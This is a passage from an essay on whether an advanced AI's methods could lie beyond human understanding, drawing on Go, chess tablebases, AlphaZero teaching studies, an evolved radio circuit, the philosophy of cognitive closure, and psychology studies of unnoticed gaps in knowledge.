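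Professionals had not thought of move 37, and at least some did not recognise it as good when they saw it, but they came to understand it. Fan Hui, a professional who had lost to AlphaGo the previous October, soon saw how the stone worked with others across the board, and players have since copied the idea. AlphaGo's win helped to persuade them. If it had lost, some might still think the move was a mistake.

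### Wins that nobody can explain

An endgame tablebase lists the result of perfect play from every chess position with a few given pieces. A program builds it by working backwards:

1. It lists every legal arrangement of the pieces and marks those in which Black is in checkmate.
2. It marks every position from which White can move to a marked one.
3. It marks every position in which all of Black's moves lead to marked ones.
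4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it finds nothing new to mark.

White can force a win from every marked position, and the number of rounds shows how long the win takes. The method needs a large memory, because six pieces can stand on 64 squares in about 69 billion ways, including some that the rules forbid, but it needs no judgement about chess.

Lewis Stiller first worked through six-piece endgames in 1991. In 2000 Ken Thompson and Peter Karrer found a position in which White, with a rook and a knight against two knights, needs 262 moves to force checkmate. By 2014 the record for the longest forced checkmate was 549 moves, with seven pieces on the board. ChessBase's *Cooks and finds with 8-piece tablebases* presents a position in which White needs 273 moves just to reach a clearly winning position, and says that readers will be confused about what the win consists of.

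A strong player usually understands a long win as a few stages, such as driving the king to the edge and then trapping it there. In the longest tablebase wins, the pieces wander around the board for hundreds of moves, and players can't find any such stages. The only progress they can see is the falling number of moves left until mate. A grandmaster who plays through the moves probably learns little more than a beginner does.

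In another sense she understands the win. The program is short, and she can see why every position it marks must be a win. She lacks an idea that would reduce the 262 moves to a dozen steps, and such an idea may not exist. So these wins come closer than move 37 to a method that people cannot understand even after an explanation, but each step is simple and the difficulty is that there are too many.

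Players can learn some of the shorter wins. ChessBase's *Frederic's chess tales* describes how Peter Leko, as a boy, worked out one winning strategy in his head while lying in bed and demonstrated it flawlessly against the computer the next morning. In the late 1970s the American grandmaster Walter Browne bet that he could beat Thompson's tablebase with a queen against a rook within the 50 moves that the rules allow. He failed, studied the endgame for a few weeks, and tried again. He then won on the 50th move, although perfect play would have taken 31.

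Tablebases have also shown that chess experts were wrong about which endgames can be won. Experts had generally thought that two bishops could not beat a knight, but the tablebase showed that the bishops win in more than 90% of positions. This endgame has only five pieces, and people had studied it for more than a century.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

If people can learn methods that they failed to think of, teaching may make an AI's strategies less mysterious to them. Schut and colleagues tested this with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. McGrath and colleagues (2022) had given some reason for optimism in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, where they reported finding many human chess concepts in the program's neural network, although nobody had put them there.

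Schut and colleagues were looking for concepts that players did not have. They began with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, which suggested that the program had learned something difficult near the end of its training. For each position they compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones it had considered. Suppose *z*⁺ is the list of numbers inside the network at one step of the preferred continuation, and *z*⁻ is the list at the same step of a worse one. They searched for a list of weights *v*, with as many zeros as possible, that gives

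*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

at every step. They treated *v* as a candidate concept, and found other positions in which the same *v* separated good continuations from bad ones.

They then applied two filters. To see whether a concept was teachable, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in these positions, trained it on some of them and tested it on others. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates. To see whether a concept was new, they checked that patterns from AlphaZero's games described it better than patterns from human games did, which removed 27.1% of the rest. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both filters.

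Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then tried to solve puzzles based on the surviving concepts. Next they studied AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, with no description in words. Finally they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
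|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). Their scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

One puzzle shows what the grandmasters had to learn. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero moved it to g5 first, let a black pawn attack it by advancing to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the shelter around Black's king, although the detour seems to waste a move. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. Without the pawn on h6, the same sacrifice would lose. Grandmasters knew every part of this plan but would not normally have combined the parts in such a position.

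A move that a player considers and rejects is even better evidence about recognition. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) report in the study's preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, that players sometimes noted AlphaZero's move but chose another. These players had thought of the move but did not recognise that it was the best one.

The study was small and had no control group of grandmasters who practised without seeing AlphaZero's answers. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that some puzzles may have been harder than others, and that the teaching may just have prompted the players to look for strange moves. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small. If scores rose on 8 concepts, fell on 2 and increased by 11 puzzles in total, the ordinary standard error across the 13 concepts must be at least 0.3. The gain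 would then be less certain, though probably still not due to chance.

The filters also limit what the result can show, because the grandmasters only saw concepts that another program had already learned from a few examples. The 97.6% of candidates that failed the first filter were not all unteachable, since many were probably familiar ideas or applied to a single position. But the study doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge would be beyond a grandmaster. It does give good evidence that the best human players can learn some of the methods they miss, and in this case they seem to have learned them in a few sessions.

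### A radio that nobody designed

An evolutionary algorithm starts with random designs, scores them, and makes new designs by combining the best ones and adding random changes. It has no general intelligence and no knowledge of what it is making. Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* describes how Layzell used such an algorithm to design electronic circuits from ten transistors and a board of programmable switches. The computer tested every design on the real board rather than in simulation.

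Layzell wanted an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate. It was meant to oscillate 25,000 times a second without the capacitors that engineers normally use to set the timing. Early trials had shown that transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, so he also gave points for a strong output signal, even if it was only noise.

Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target. Some other circuits scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that their output was a weak signal whose frequency kept changing. They seem to have been amplifying radio waves from computers elsewhere in the laboratory, which stayed steady enough to score well during the two thousandths of a second in which the computer measured each circuit. Metal tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial. When somebody put a hand near one of these circuits, its output voltage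 rose.

In Bird and Layzell's account, the radio circuits never oscillated stably, and they got high scores because Layzell had rewarded amplification. How We Get To Next's popular article *Superintelligence Now!* makes the algorithm look cleverer. It says that the design settled on a reliable signal, almost identical to that of an oscillator built by engineers, by picking up the rhythm of nearby computers.

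An engineer who saw only the wiring of a radio circuit would not have expected it to score well, because the diagram does not show the computers across the room. She would easily understand the circuit once she knew about them. The circuits that did oscillate are harder to explain, and Bird and Layzell could not establish exactly how they worked. Replacing the transistors with supposedly identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%, and a simulation of the circuits did not oscillate at all. Some stopped working when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

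So a search with no factual knowledge found methods its makers had not thought of and could not fully explain afterwards. Arbital's account of strong uncontainability, in which the agent knows something that people don't, is too narrow, because testing designs in a rich domain can take the place of knowledge. The algorithm could not have found the radio in an ordinary simulation because, as Bird and Layzell point out, a programmer has to decide in advance which outside influences a simulation will include.

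Surprise alone is not evidence of a superior mind. Arbital notes that a program less competent than people overall can still surprise them by searching where they find it hard to look. The weaker side can surprise the stronger one too. In the fourth game of the Go match, Lee played a move that AlphaGo had calculated a human would play about one time in 10,000. AlphaGo replied badly and lost, though later analysis suggests that it had a good answer.

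Repeated success under varied conditions is better evidence that a plan works than a single success. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol four games to one while he was trying to find its weaknesses. The evolved radio circuits picked up their signal from nearby computers, so they would have lost it in a room without any.

### Unknown domains and past centuries

One argument for expecting strong uncontainability from a superintelligence is that people know little about some domains. Human psychology is an example, because it is complicated and discoveries about it have often been surprising. In a well-known experiment by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris, people watched a video and counted the passes between basketball players. About half did not notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the game. Someone told beforehand of a plan to keep viewers from noticing the gorilla by having them count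 passes would probably have said that it could not work.

Psychology probably contains many other effects that people would not believe in advance, but an AI would have to find them. Layzell's equipment could test a circuit in about a hundredth of a second, so the algorithm could try a great many bad designs. An experiment on people takes minutes at least, and they may notice something odd. This would be much less of a problem for an AI that talked to millions of people at once. The argument is therefore stronger for a widely used AI than for one that talks to a few careful researchers, and it is weak in domains where people already know the rules that matter.

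The other argument appeals to history. People in the tenth century could not have recognised many twentieth-century methods, and important discoveries probably remain to be made. On this argument, if a thousand years made so much difference between members of the same species, a mind much better than a human one should have methods at least as strange to us.

What people in different eras could understand is weak evidence about the effects of intelligence, because they also differed in knowledge. Ibn al-Haytham, who wrote a great work on optics in the early eleventh century, was surely cleverer than most people who now install air conditioners. Yet they can explain how an air conditioner works, and he could not have designed one. That difference comes from centuries of experiments, instruments and books, so it doesn't directly measure what a better brain would add.

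A weaker form of the historical argument can survive this objection. If people can fall so far behind others who are no more intelligent, strong uncontainability doesn't require greater intelligence. Any group that learned enough new facts would have methods that outsiders did not recognise. How We Get To Next suggests that tools and institutions can amount to a kind of superintelligence, because they let people foresee problems that no individual could. By the same reasoning, a large population of AIs that shared its discoveries might outgrow human understanding even if no single AI was smarter than a person.

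But the twentieth century had a thousand more years of accumulated knowledge than the tenth, whereas an AI would start with roughly what people know now. It could get ahead by working out what follows from known facts, as AI systems have done in mathematics, or by finding new ones. No one, however intelligent, could have deduced the electric motor from tenth-century books, because the necessary experiments had not been done. AIs that worked a hundred times faster than people could do a thousand years of research in ten, but only if their experiments also ran a hundred times faster.

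How soon AI methods become unrecognisable may therefore depend as much on laboratories as on intelligence. Comparing centuries also cannot show whether any methods are ones no human could ever understand, because humans invented everything that would have baffled a tenth-century householder.

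## Whether some ideas are permanently beyond human minds

A tenth-century householder could have learned how an air conditioner works, because he lacked only information. Cognitive closure, a mind's permanent inability to grasp some concept even with explanation, time and tools, would be a worse problem. If "imagine" means "understand after explanation", the second part of Romero's argument depends on closure, or on something with the same effect, because AI can permanently exceed people's understanding only if there is a limit to what people can come to understand.

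### The case for closure

The term "cognitive closure" comes from the philosopher Colin McGinn's 1989 paper *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* A kind of mind is closed to a property or a theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to a grasp of it. Monkeys can grasp things that rats can't, and people can grasp things that monkeys can't, such as what an electron is. McGinn thinks that minds, like bodies, are products of biology, so nothing guarantees that the human mind can grasp every truth. Something we can't grasp could still be real without being magical, just as electrons exist even though monkeys can't think about them.

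His own example is how the brain produces consciousness. He is sure that some natural property of the brain explains it, but he thinks people can never form the concept of that property. Introspection shows them their conscious states but not how those states depend on the brain. He also argues that people cannot have the full theory of how a bat's brain produces the experience of echolocation. The theory would refer to that experience, so anyone who had the theory would understand the experience too, and people cannot conceive of what echolocation feels like to a bat.

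Dennett (1991) reviews McGinn's book on the subject in *The Brain and its Boundaries*. He objects that McGinn assumes the first step about bats without arguing for it. Dennett accepts that some things may always be beyond human understanding, but complains that McGinn declared consciousness one of them without looking at the concepts cognitive scientists were developing.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor called the same condition epistemic boundedness. He held that learning a language never gives anyone a new concept, so every concept a person will ever have is in some sense present at birth. People could never grasp an idea that required any other concept. Dennett points out that, on this view, Aristotle must have had the concepts of an aeroplane and an electron but never used them. This makes Fodor's view less pessimistic than it sounds, because if people were born with even the concept of an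 electron, which was useless for most of human history, they may not lack many others.

Fodor (1983), in *Modularity of Mind*, also suggests that people may never understand thought itself. He argues that some parts of the mind, such as those that process speech, are specialised mechanisms that work largely on their own, and that science may have a serious hope of explaining only these parts. But he presents this as a gloomy remark about research strategy, and slow progress in 1983 is weak evidence about what people can ever know.

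The linguist Noam Chomsky considers it a truism that human understanding has limits. In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding* (2014), he argues that the genes that let people grow arms and legs also prevent them from growing wings, and that genes should both enable and limit mental capacities in the same way. Rats never learn to run a maze whose solution depends on prime numbers, however long they train, because they lack the concept. A differently built intelligence might find questions beyond human understanding as simple as people find that maze.

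Chomsky is surely right that human minds have some limits, but it doesn't follow that any important truth is beyond human understanding. People can fly in aircraft even though they have no wings. Chomsky himself notes that people cannot navigate as ants and bees do but can sometimes match them by using instruments.

### What evolution would supply

David Wolpert's *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022) gives reasons to think that the limits are severe. The first is that brains need a lot of energy. Wolpert writes that only the heart and liver use more per kilogram. An ancestor with more brain than she needed would have had to find extra food to run it, so natural selection should have produced only as much intelligence as a social omnivore needed in the African forest and savanna. If a complete science requires an ability that neither helped in that life nor came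 as a side effect of something that did, then people do not have it.

The conclusion follows, but the supposition already assumes most of it. Nobody needed quantum mechanics on the savanna, yet people later invented it. Wolpert finds this puzzling, and suggests that tools, writing and culture extended people's minds, which then made better tools. He doubts that this process has added any wholly new kind of ability to those people started with. He may be right, but the energy brains use isn't enough to show it, because the same reasoning would have led someone 50,000 years ago to predict that humans would never do physics. Vlerick (2014) states this objection in the title of his paper, *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*.

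Wolpert's second argument is statistical. Human science contains things that no member of any other species can understand, so every other species lacks some ability needed to understand physical reality fully. Wolpert uses Laplace's law of succession to conclude that humans very probably lack one too.

Laplace's rule applies to repeated trials in which the chance of a given result is unknown and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. If the result has occurred in *s* of *n* trials, the probability that it will occur in the next one is

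(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

Here each species is a trial, and the result is whether it is deficient. If all *n* other species are deficient, the probability that humans are too is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). With ten other species, this is 11/12, or about 92%. Wolpert gives no figures but speaks of billions of species. With five billion, the chance that humans are not deficient is about one in five billion.

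The same calculation gives a chance of one in five billion that humans can do long division, since no other species can. The rule fails there because it applies only when nothing known beforehand distinguishes the next case from the earlier ones. Humans have writing, mathematics and experiments, and Wolpert counts other species as deficient because they cannot follow what humans have done with these tools. If the sample includes only earlier species with written mathematics, *n* is 0 and the rule gives 1/2, the probability it assigns before any evidence. The first species to do science would also find all the others deficient whether or not it had a deficiency itself, so humans would see the same thing in either case.

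A third and better argument is that both the highest intelligence on Earth and the variety of mental abilities have grown over evolutionary history. Wolpert expects future organisms to have abilities that no living species has. A participant on the forum LessWrong made a similar point after the pseudonymous writer DragonGod asked whether an AI could think a thought that no human could ever understand. The participant noted that humans built civilisations almost as soon, in evolutionary terms, as any species could, so they are probably close to the minimum intelligence needed to build one.

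The evolutionary argument is that it would be a strange coincidence if the first species able to do any science were also able to do all of it. Whether the argument succeeds depends on whether the ability to do some science is enough to eventually do all of it. If it is, even the first species with that ability could eventually do all of science, and there would be no coincidence.

### The form of mathematics

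Wolpert also finds it suspicious that all human mathematics consists of finite strings of symbols from a finite alphabet, because human language has the same form. People developed language for purposes such as talking round a campfire. He says that an ant that could describe its world only in pheromone trails might think itself lucky that the universe could be described that way. Mathematicians study logics with infinitely long sentences, but they define those logics in finite sentences. Wolpert thinks they can refer to such structures without being able to grasp them.

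If part of reality cannot be described in finite strings, people may never understand it. But both this limit and the limit on what a language can describe would also apply to a superintelligence running on a digital computer, because everything it stores is a finite string of 0s and 1s.

The same is true of Wolpert's hierarchy of machines. The lowest is an ordinary computer. The next has an "oracle", a device that instantly determines whether any ordinary program will ever stop, and each machine above that has a more powerful oracle. Every machine can solve problems that those below it cannot, however long they run. But nobody knows how to build even the weakest oracle, so a superintelligence on ordinary hardware would be on the lowest level with a person using pencil and paper. Wolpert says these limits are not his main concern, because people who can describe a limit can conceive of what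 they are missing.

Wolpert's main concern is what people cannot conceive of at all. A paramecium, a single-celled organism, cannot answer questions about physics and has no notion of a question. He asks whether there are also mental constructs that humans cannot imagine and that are as basic as questions and answers.

Dennett used a similar observation against McGinn. A monkey cannot understand the answers to questions about electrons, or even the questions, and it "isn't baffled, not even a little bit". People, unlike the monkey, do understand the question of how the brain produces consciousness. Dennett asks for an example of a creature that definitely understands a question but definitely could never understand the answer. McGinn had suggested that children are often in this position, but only "for a while", so a child who grows up to learn the answer is not an example.

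Dennett's point weakens McGinn's case but makes Wolpert's harder to dismiss. If a mind closed to an idea feels no bafflement, people could be missing constructs without noticing. But the only evidence for a missing construct is the analogy with simpler creatures. Wolpert proposes asking our evolutionary successors, biological or artificial, whether such constructs exist, and he expects these successors within 50 to 100 years. An AI might well reply that they do, but by hypothesis it could not show people one, so they would have to decide whether to believe it.

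### Universal minds

The physicist David Deutsch takes the opposite view in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, arguing that humans are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be explained. Some of the support for this comes from computing. In 1936 Alan Turing based his model of a computer on a clerk working with pencil and paper, and proved that one such machine can imitate any other if it has the right instructions. A person with unlimited paper and time could follow those instructions by hand, and so carry out any computation that a computer can, including one that runs a superintelligence. On this view, the superintelligence has more speed and memory than a person, but people can get more of both by using machines.

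People make mistakes, but paper can help with those too. Suppose a calculation consists of 5,000 yes-or-no steps and she gets one step in a thousand wrong. She has a 0.7% chance of finishing without an error. If she does each step three times and takes the majority answer, her error rate falls to about three in a million, and her chance of success rises to 98.5%. With more repetitions she could manage longer calculations. But someone who got most steps wrong would do even worse by repeating them, so a sharp threshold is possible, at least for carrying out instructions. These figures hold only if her errors are independent, which they would not be if she had misunderstood a rule.

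A person can carry out instructions without understanding what they achieve. A language model with 100 billion parameters does roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions to produce one word, or part of one. A person doing one a second without sleep would take about 6,300 years, and at the end she would have no idea why that word came next. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point in 1980 with a thought experiment about a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in it by following written rules. Some philosophers reply that the whole system, including the man, the rules and the paper, understands Chinese. Even if they are right, the man doesn't, and the question here is what the person could understand.

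So besides Turing's result, Deutsch needs it to be true that anyone who can invent and criticise explanations can eventually reach any explanation, and no theorem establishes this. Chomsky, discussing the book, finds no argument in it that meets his concerns. He accepts that the search for better explanations may be infinite, but points out that something infinite can still have limits. For example, English has infinitely many sentences but does not include the sentences of Greek. This example is weaker than it looks, because people can say in English most of what they can say in Greek. His better example is that there are infinitely many whole numbers, yet they leave out most of the numbers on a line.

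Another objection is that universality has to begin at some level of intelligence. In the LessWrong discussion, one side claims that an intelligent human with enough motivation, equipment and time could grasp anything. A sceptic asks whether this is true of a person with an IQ of 70, then 80, then 90, and finally asks at what IQ it becomes true. If there is no such threshold because universality comes in degrees, some possible mind may have more of it than the cleverest human.

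Defenders could say that the line falls below all healthy adults, but they would then have to explain why so many adults fail to learn quantum mechanics. Lack of time and interest explains some of these failures, but perhaps not all. Defenders could also define universality as the ability to carry out any computation, given unlimited memory. But participants in the discussion suggest that an ant's brain may pass that test, and nobody thinks an ant could learn quantum mechanics. One defender replies that the learning software matters, not the neural hardware. That distinction is reasonable, but the discussion never produces a testable definition of universal learning. A threshold can exist even if nobody knows where it is, but Deutsch's claim is a conjecture until somebody can say what would count as crossing it.

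### Minds with tools

Dennett observes that the brains people are born with probably can't grasp long division without pencil and paper. Boudry (2023) similarly distinguishes the limits of a bare brain from those of a scaffolded one, supported by tools and other people. A mathematician who writes down each step needs to keep only a few of them in mind, and she can use a colleague's result without working it out herself.

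People can combine such aids endlessly, so Boudry challenges anyone who declares a mystery insoluble to show that no possible combination would bring people closer to solving it. This is a fair demand of McGinn, who says that people will never solve one particular problem. But nobody could examine every combination, so a failure to meet the challenge does not show that every problem is soluble. Chomsky's example of the whole numbers applies here too, since endless combinations could still leave something out.

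"Understanding" something can mean having a true theory of it or grasping that theory intuitively, and tools can let people have the first without the second. Vlerick and Boudry (2017) draw this distinction in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*. Physicists can predict very accurately what subatomic particles do, but perhaps nobody intuitively grasps how a particle can be in two places at once. People can also intuitively grasp a false theory, as astronomers once did with the idea that the Sun goes round the Earth. Vlerick and Boudry argue that McGinn shows at most that people may never intuitively grasp how the brain produces consciousness. People might still find and use the true theory.

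A good example from Chomsky's history of physics is Newton, who thought it absurd that one body could act on another across empty space, even though his own theory of gravity implied it. Physicists used the theory anyway, and later generations stopped finding the idea strange. Chomsky believes that scientists lowered their aims at this point, from making the world intelligible to making theories about it intelligible. Vlerick and Boudry would say that physicists had a true or nearly true theory, whether or not it made them uncomfortable.

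A usable theory is often enough to foresee what an AI could do. An engineer who cannot picture gravity acting across empty space can still calculate where a satellite will go. So even if human brains never change, better tools will let people use more theories and, to some extent, understand more. Those tools may include AI. Chess grandmasters, for example, have learned new ideas from AlphaZero.

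### Three ways to be smarter

Whether people could follow a superintelligence depends partly on what makes it superior. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes three forms. A speed superintelligence, like Vinge's weakly superhuman mind, does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose joint performance far exceeds anything that exists now. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

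A person could in principle follow the reasoning of a speed superintelligence, because it thinks nothing that a person could not think, but in practice the difference in speed might be overwhelming. A mind running a million times faster than a human one would do a year's thinking in about 32 seconds and eighty years' thinking in about 42 minutes. If it spent more than 42 minutes on an idea and nobody could shorten the reasoning, a person who began working through it at birth would not finish within an eighty-year life. She could still understand the idea if she had enough time.

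Explanations are usually much shorter than the work behind them. Students learn in a year the calculus that took mathematicians many centuries to develop. But the fast mind would do about 900 years of thinking in an eight-hour day. Even if a person could learn its results in a thousandth of the thinking time behind them, each day's work would take about 11 months to learn.

If the members of a collective superintelligence had minds like people's, a person could follow any one member's contribution but might still fail to see how the contributions fit together. Wolpert notes that human working memory holds about seven items, and the person could write the rest down but would have to keep going back to her notes. A large enough group of people could follow the whole thing in the sense that some member understood each part, which is how people already build airliners.

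Wolpert expects AI to outgrow human understanding in this collective form, through networks of AIs that make contracts with one another in code. As an example of what may come, he gives the crash of 2010, when simple trading programs reacting to one another cut the Dow Jones share index by 1,000 points within minutes. He also describes steps in evolution in which individuals became parts of a larger individual, as single cells did in the first animals. Those steps suggest how AI could become impossible for a person to follow. No cell in a brain understands what the brain is thinking, and if AIs became as closely joined as cells, no part of the system would have thoughts of its own for a person to follow.

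Quality superintelligence is the only kind that a smaller mind might be unable to follow even with unlimited time. To support this possibility, Bostrom cites people with a specific deficit, such as an inability to recognise faces, who are otherwise as intelligent as anyone else. Such deficits suggest that some human talents depend on specialised brain circuits, so there may be other talents for which no human has the circuits. This doesn't show that any idea is permanently beyond human minds, because someone who can't recognise faces can often identify people by their hair, voice or walk. There may be slow substitutes for the missing talents too, though perhaps not for all of them.

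A difference in quality can also be hard to tell from a difference in quantity. Seven items form 21 pairs, and a million form about 500 billion. A mind that could consider all million at once would notice connections that a person with a card index could confirm but would almost certainly never find. One participant in the LessWrong discussion argues that the distinction is a distraction, because an AI powerful enough to destroy humanity would be equally dangerous either way. That is true of the danger, but the distinction still matters for understanding an AI's plans. Explanations and better tools could help people follow those plans if the difference is one of quantity, but they might not help at all with some differences in quality.

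### The chimpanzee and calculus

Moitra's chimpanzee is good evidence that closure happens to some minds. Unlike the tenth-century householder, chimpanzees have had teachers. Researchers have taught them to use signs and to match numerals to numbers of objects, but no chimpanzee has learned algebra, let alone calculus.

One participant in the LessWrong discussion nevertheless thinks that chimpanzee brains are about as universal as human ones, and that chimpanzees fail at mathematics because of their short lives, limited working memory and lack of teaching. Working memory, at least, seems a poor explanation. In a 2007 study at Kyoto University, a young chimpanzee, Ayumu, remembered the positions of briefly flashed numerals better than students did, although people who practised the task later matched him. If chimpanzees do well at such tasks but cannot learn algebra, they must lack something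 else, and language is the obvious candidate.

Moitra's comparison also exaggerates how much brains alone explain. Modern humans have existed for roughly 300,000 years, but nobody had calculus until the 17th century. A baby born 20,000 years ago and brought up today could presumably learn it at school. The example therefore combines a difference between humans and chimpanzees with the effect of thousands of years of shared learning, which the human brain made possible.

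*The end of inquiry?* asks whether reaching the limits of science would feel like hitting a brick wall or getting bogged down in a swamp. Comparing humans with chimpanzees can't answer this. The species between them are extinct, so the difference could have arisen suddenly or gradually. Even if language appeared suddenly, the comparison would not show whether another such change is possible beyond humans. A participant in the LessWrong discussion asks which part of the case for human universality a chimpanzee could not have made after looking at an ant. A chimpanzee could not have made any of it, because it has no language to argue in. That is a real difference between the two species, but humans' ability to ask whether their minds are limited does not show that their minds are unlimited.

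The comparison therefore supports neither a sharp threshold nor a gradual decline. Evidence from people is more useful, and it favours a gradual decline for ideas that people can state. As mathematical proofs get longer, fewer people can follow them, and the rest rely on specialists or on programs that check proofs. People also differ by degrees in how much mathematics they can learn and how quickly. But we can't use this evidence to judge whether some ideas are beyond us in the way that the paramecium's question is beyond it, because a person who reached such a limit would not notice it.

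A practical version of Romero's conclusion holds even if some ideas are only very slow for humans to understand, rather than permanently beyond them. If an explanation of an AI's plan takes longer to follow than people have before the AI acts, they will not understand the plan in time, even if later generations could.

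## How well people judge what they have not thought of

A person who can never grasp an idea will not notice that she lacks it. People also overlook ideas they could easily have had. Psychologists can test whether people notice these gaps by giving them a puzzle whose answers are all known.

### Missed words

Deanna Caputo and David Dunning ran tests of this kind in 2005. In one, which Dunning describes in *The Dunning–Kruger Effect* (2011), participants played Boggle, a game of finding English words in a four-by-four grid of letters. They spent three minutes on each of three grids and then rated how well they had done. Some participants' grids contained many more words than other participants' grids.

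On average, players thought they had missed 18 words, but they had missed 154. Their guesses did not correlate significantly with the number they had actually missed (r = −0.15). Players whose grids contained far more words did not guess that they had missed more.

Caputo and Dunning then showed the players the words they had missed. Before this, the players' ratings of their own ability depended on the words they had found, with a statistical weight of 0.63, and not at all on the words they had missed. Afterwards, players who had missed more words tended to rate themselves lower, with a weight of −0.29. In a follow-up study, players bet less money on beating another student after seeing what they had missed.

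A player may miss a word through a failure of imagination or because she does not know it. Dunning prints a grid that contains 15 words, including "ink", "knife", "knop" and "jink". A player who overlooks "ink" recognises it as soon as somebody points to it. If she has never met "knop", she could hardly have found it, and she might not believe that it is a word. The figure of 154 probably includes both kinds of missed word.

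*You can't be blamed for the unknown unknowns* (Jarrett, 2005) describes similar results when students looked for an artist's name hidden in his paintings and for grammatical errors in a text. Caputo and Dunning also asked graduate students in psychology to find the flaws in four studies. The students' ratings of their own work did not account for the flaws they had missed. After learning what they had missed, they lowered their opinion of their skills, except for the skills they used in their own research.

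People may reliably notice one kind of mistake and rarely notice another. Dunning describes a study in which first-year nursing students watched videos of themselves dressing a wound. On average they saw about three mistakes that could have contaminated the wound, while their instructors saw more than six. The students caught 92% of the mistakes with gloves but only 15% of those with swabs, so catching every glove mistake gave a student no reason to think she would also catch the swab mistakes.

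Dunning's explanation is that in many fields, judging an answer takes the same skill as producing one. Someone who doesn't know the rules of grammar will write bad sentences and also fail to see what is wrong with them. So in these fields, recognising that a method would work may be no easier than devising it, although some other answers, such as a number's factors, are easier to check than to find.

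The best-known evidence for this explanation is less secure than the Boggle result. Of 141 students who had just taken an exam, those in the bottom quarter scored at about the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves near the 60th. Critics object that chance can produce part of this pattern, since the lowest scorers include people who had an unlucky day. In a talk recorded in *Why Do Fools Think They Are Wise?* (Patton and Dunning, 2026), Dunning replied that researchers have established ways to correct for this and have used them to examine the effect. The criticism doesn't apply to the Boggle gap between 18 and 154, because that gap doesn't depend on ranking the players.

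More education doesn't always help. Dunning also described a course on psychology and law. By the end, 83% of the students claimed some knowledge of legal concepts that his group had made up, far more than in a comparison class. The course had presumably taught them enough for an invented term to sound familiar. An AI specialist might similarly find it easy to describe what a superintelligence would do, and mistake this ease for knowledge.

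Thinking about missing information seems to reduce overconfidence. In *Known unknowns*, a study of confidence in answers to trivia questions, people who thought more about what they didn't know were less overconfident. Asking people to list these unknowns before they gave their confidence also reduced overconfidence. But a list can only contain gaps that someone has noticed. A Boggle player who lists "words beginning with K" as a gap may then find "knife", but that entry won't lead her to "ink".

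### Imagining a mind that knows everything

Another experiment, reported in *Approaching an Understanding of Omniscience from the Preschool Years to Early Adulthood* (Lane, Wellman and Evans, 2014), tested how people think about a mind that exceeds theirs. The researchers told 180 children and adults about a character, Ms. Smart (Mr. Smart for boys and men), who "knows everything about everything". To demonstrate this, the experimenter showed each participant a closed box, and the character correctly said it held a stapler.

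They tested the breadth of her knowledge by asking whether she knew various facts, such as what the participant was thinking. They tested its depth by comparing her with experts in their own fields, for example by asking whether she or a mechanic knew more about repairing a car. The correct answer always follows from the description, since nobody can know more than someone who knows everything.

In the second of their two studies, they asked 118 participants about seven kinds of facts and whether each participant's mother knew those facts.

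| | Age 3 to 4½ | Age 4½ to 6½ | Age 6½ to 11 | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Said Ms. Smart knew all seven kinds | 29% | 64% | 71% | 85% |
| Said their mother did | 14% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Who knows more in an expert's own field | Usually the expert | No clear preference | No clear preference | Usually Ms. Smart |

Even the youngest children thought Ms. Smart knew more than their mothers, and nearly all of them said she knew more about colds than a mechanic. But they thought the mechanic knew more about cars. They also explained her knowledge in ordinary ways, saying she had asked somebody or seen the weather on television. Children who could imagine unlikely events, such as someone painting polka dots on an aeroplane, thought she knew about a wider range of things.

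Adults can make a similar mistake when they are not thinking about the definition of "all-knowing". Lane and colleagues describe a 1996 experiment by Justin Barrett and Frank Keil in which students said that God knows everything, then read stories about God answering prayers. When the students retold the stories, they often had God finish with one prayer before attending to the next. A later review, *Constructing Ideas of the Supernatural* (Lane, 2021), concludes that children and adults may only gradually approach an understanding of what it means to know everything.

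The experiment shows that people can accept a description of a superior mind and still reason about it as if it had human limits. An AI forecaster could similarly accept that a superintelligence would have encyclopaedic knowledge but assume that the best surgeons would still know more about surgery.

It shows much less about whether people can imagine what such a mind would do. An adult who says that Ms. Smart knows more about cars than a mechanic has applied a rule. He doesn't know what the extra knowledge is, and nobody asked him to say. He has named an outcome without considering any method. The comparison of children with adults also doesn't measure the distance between people and AI. Children learn to apply the rule as they grow up, and both groups were judging an imaginary character with no limits. A real AI would have limits, so a person who thinks that a mechanic knows more than the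 AI about a particular old car could be right.

Most participants were white, middle-class residents of southeastern Michigan, and Lane and colleagues say people of other backgrounds and faiths may differ.

### Theories that scientists had not thought of

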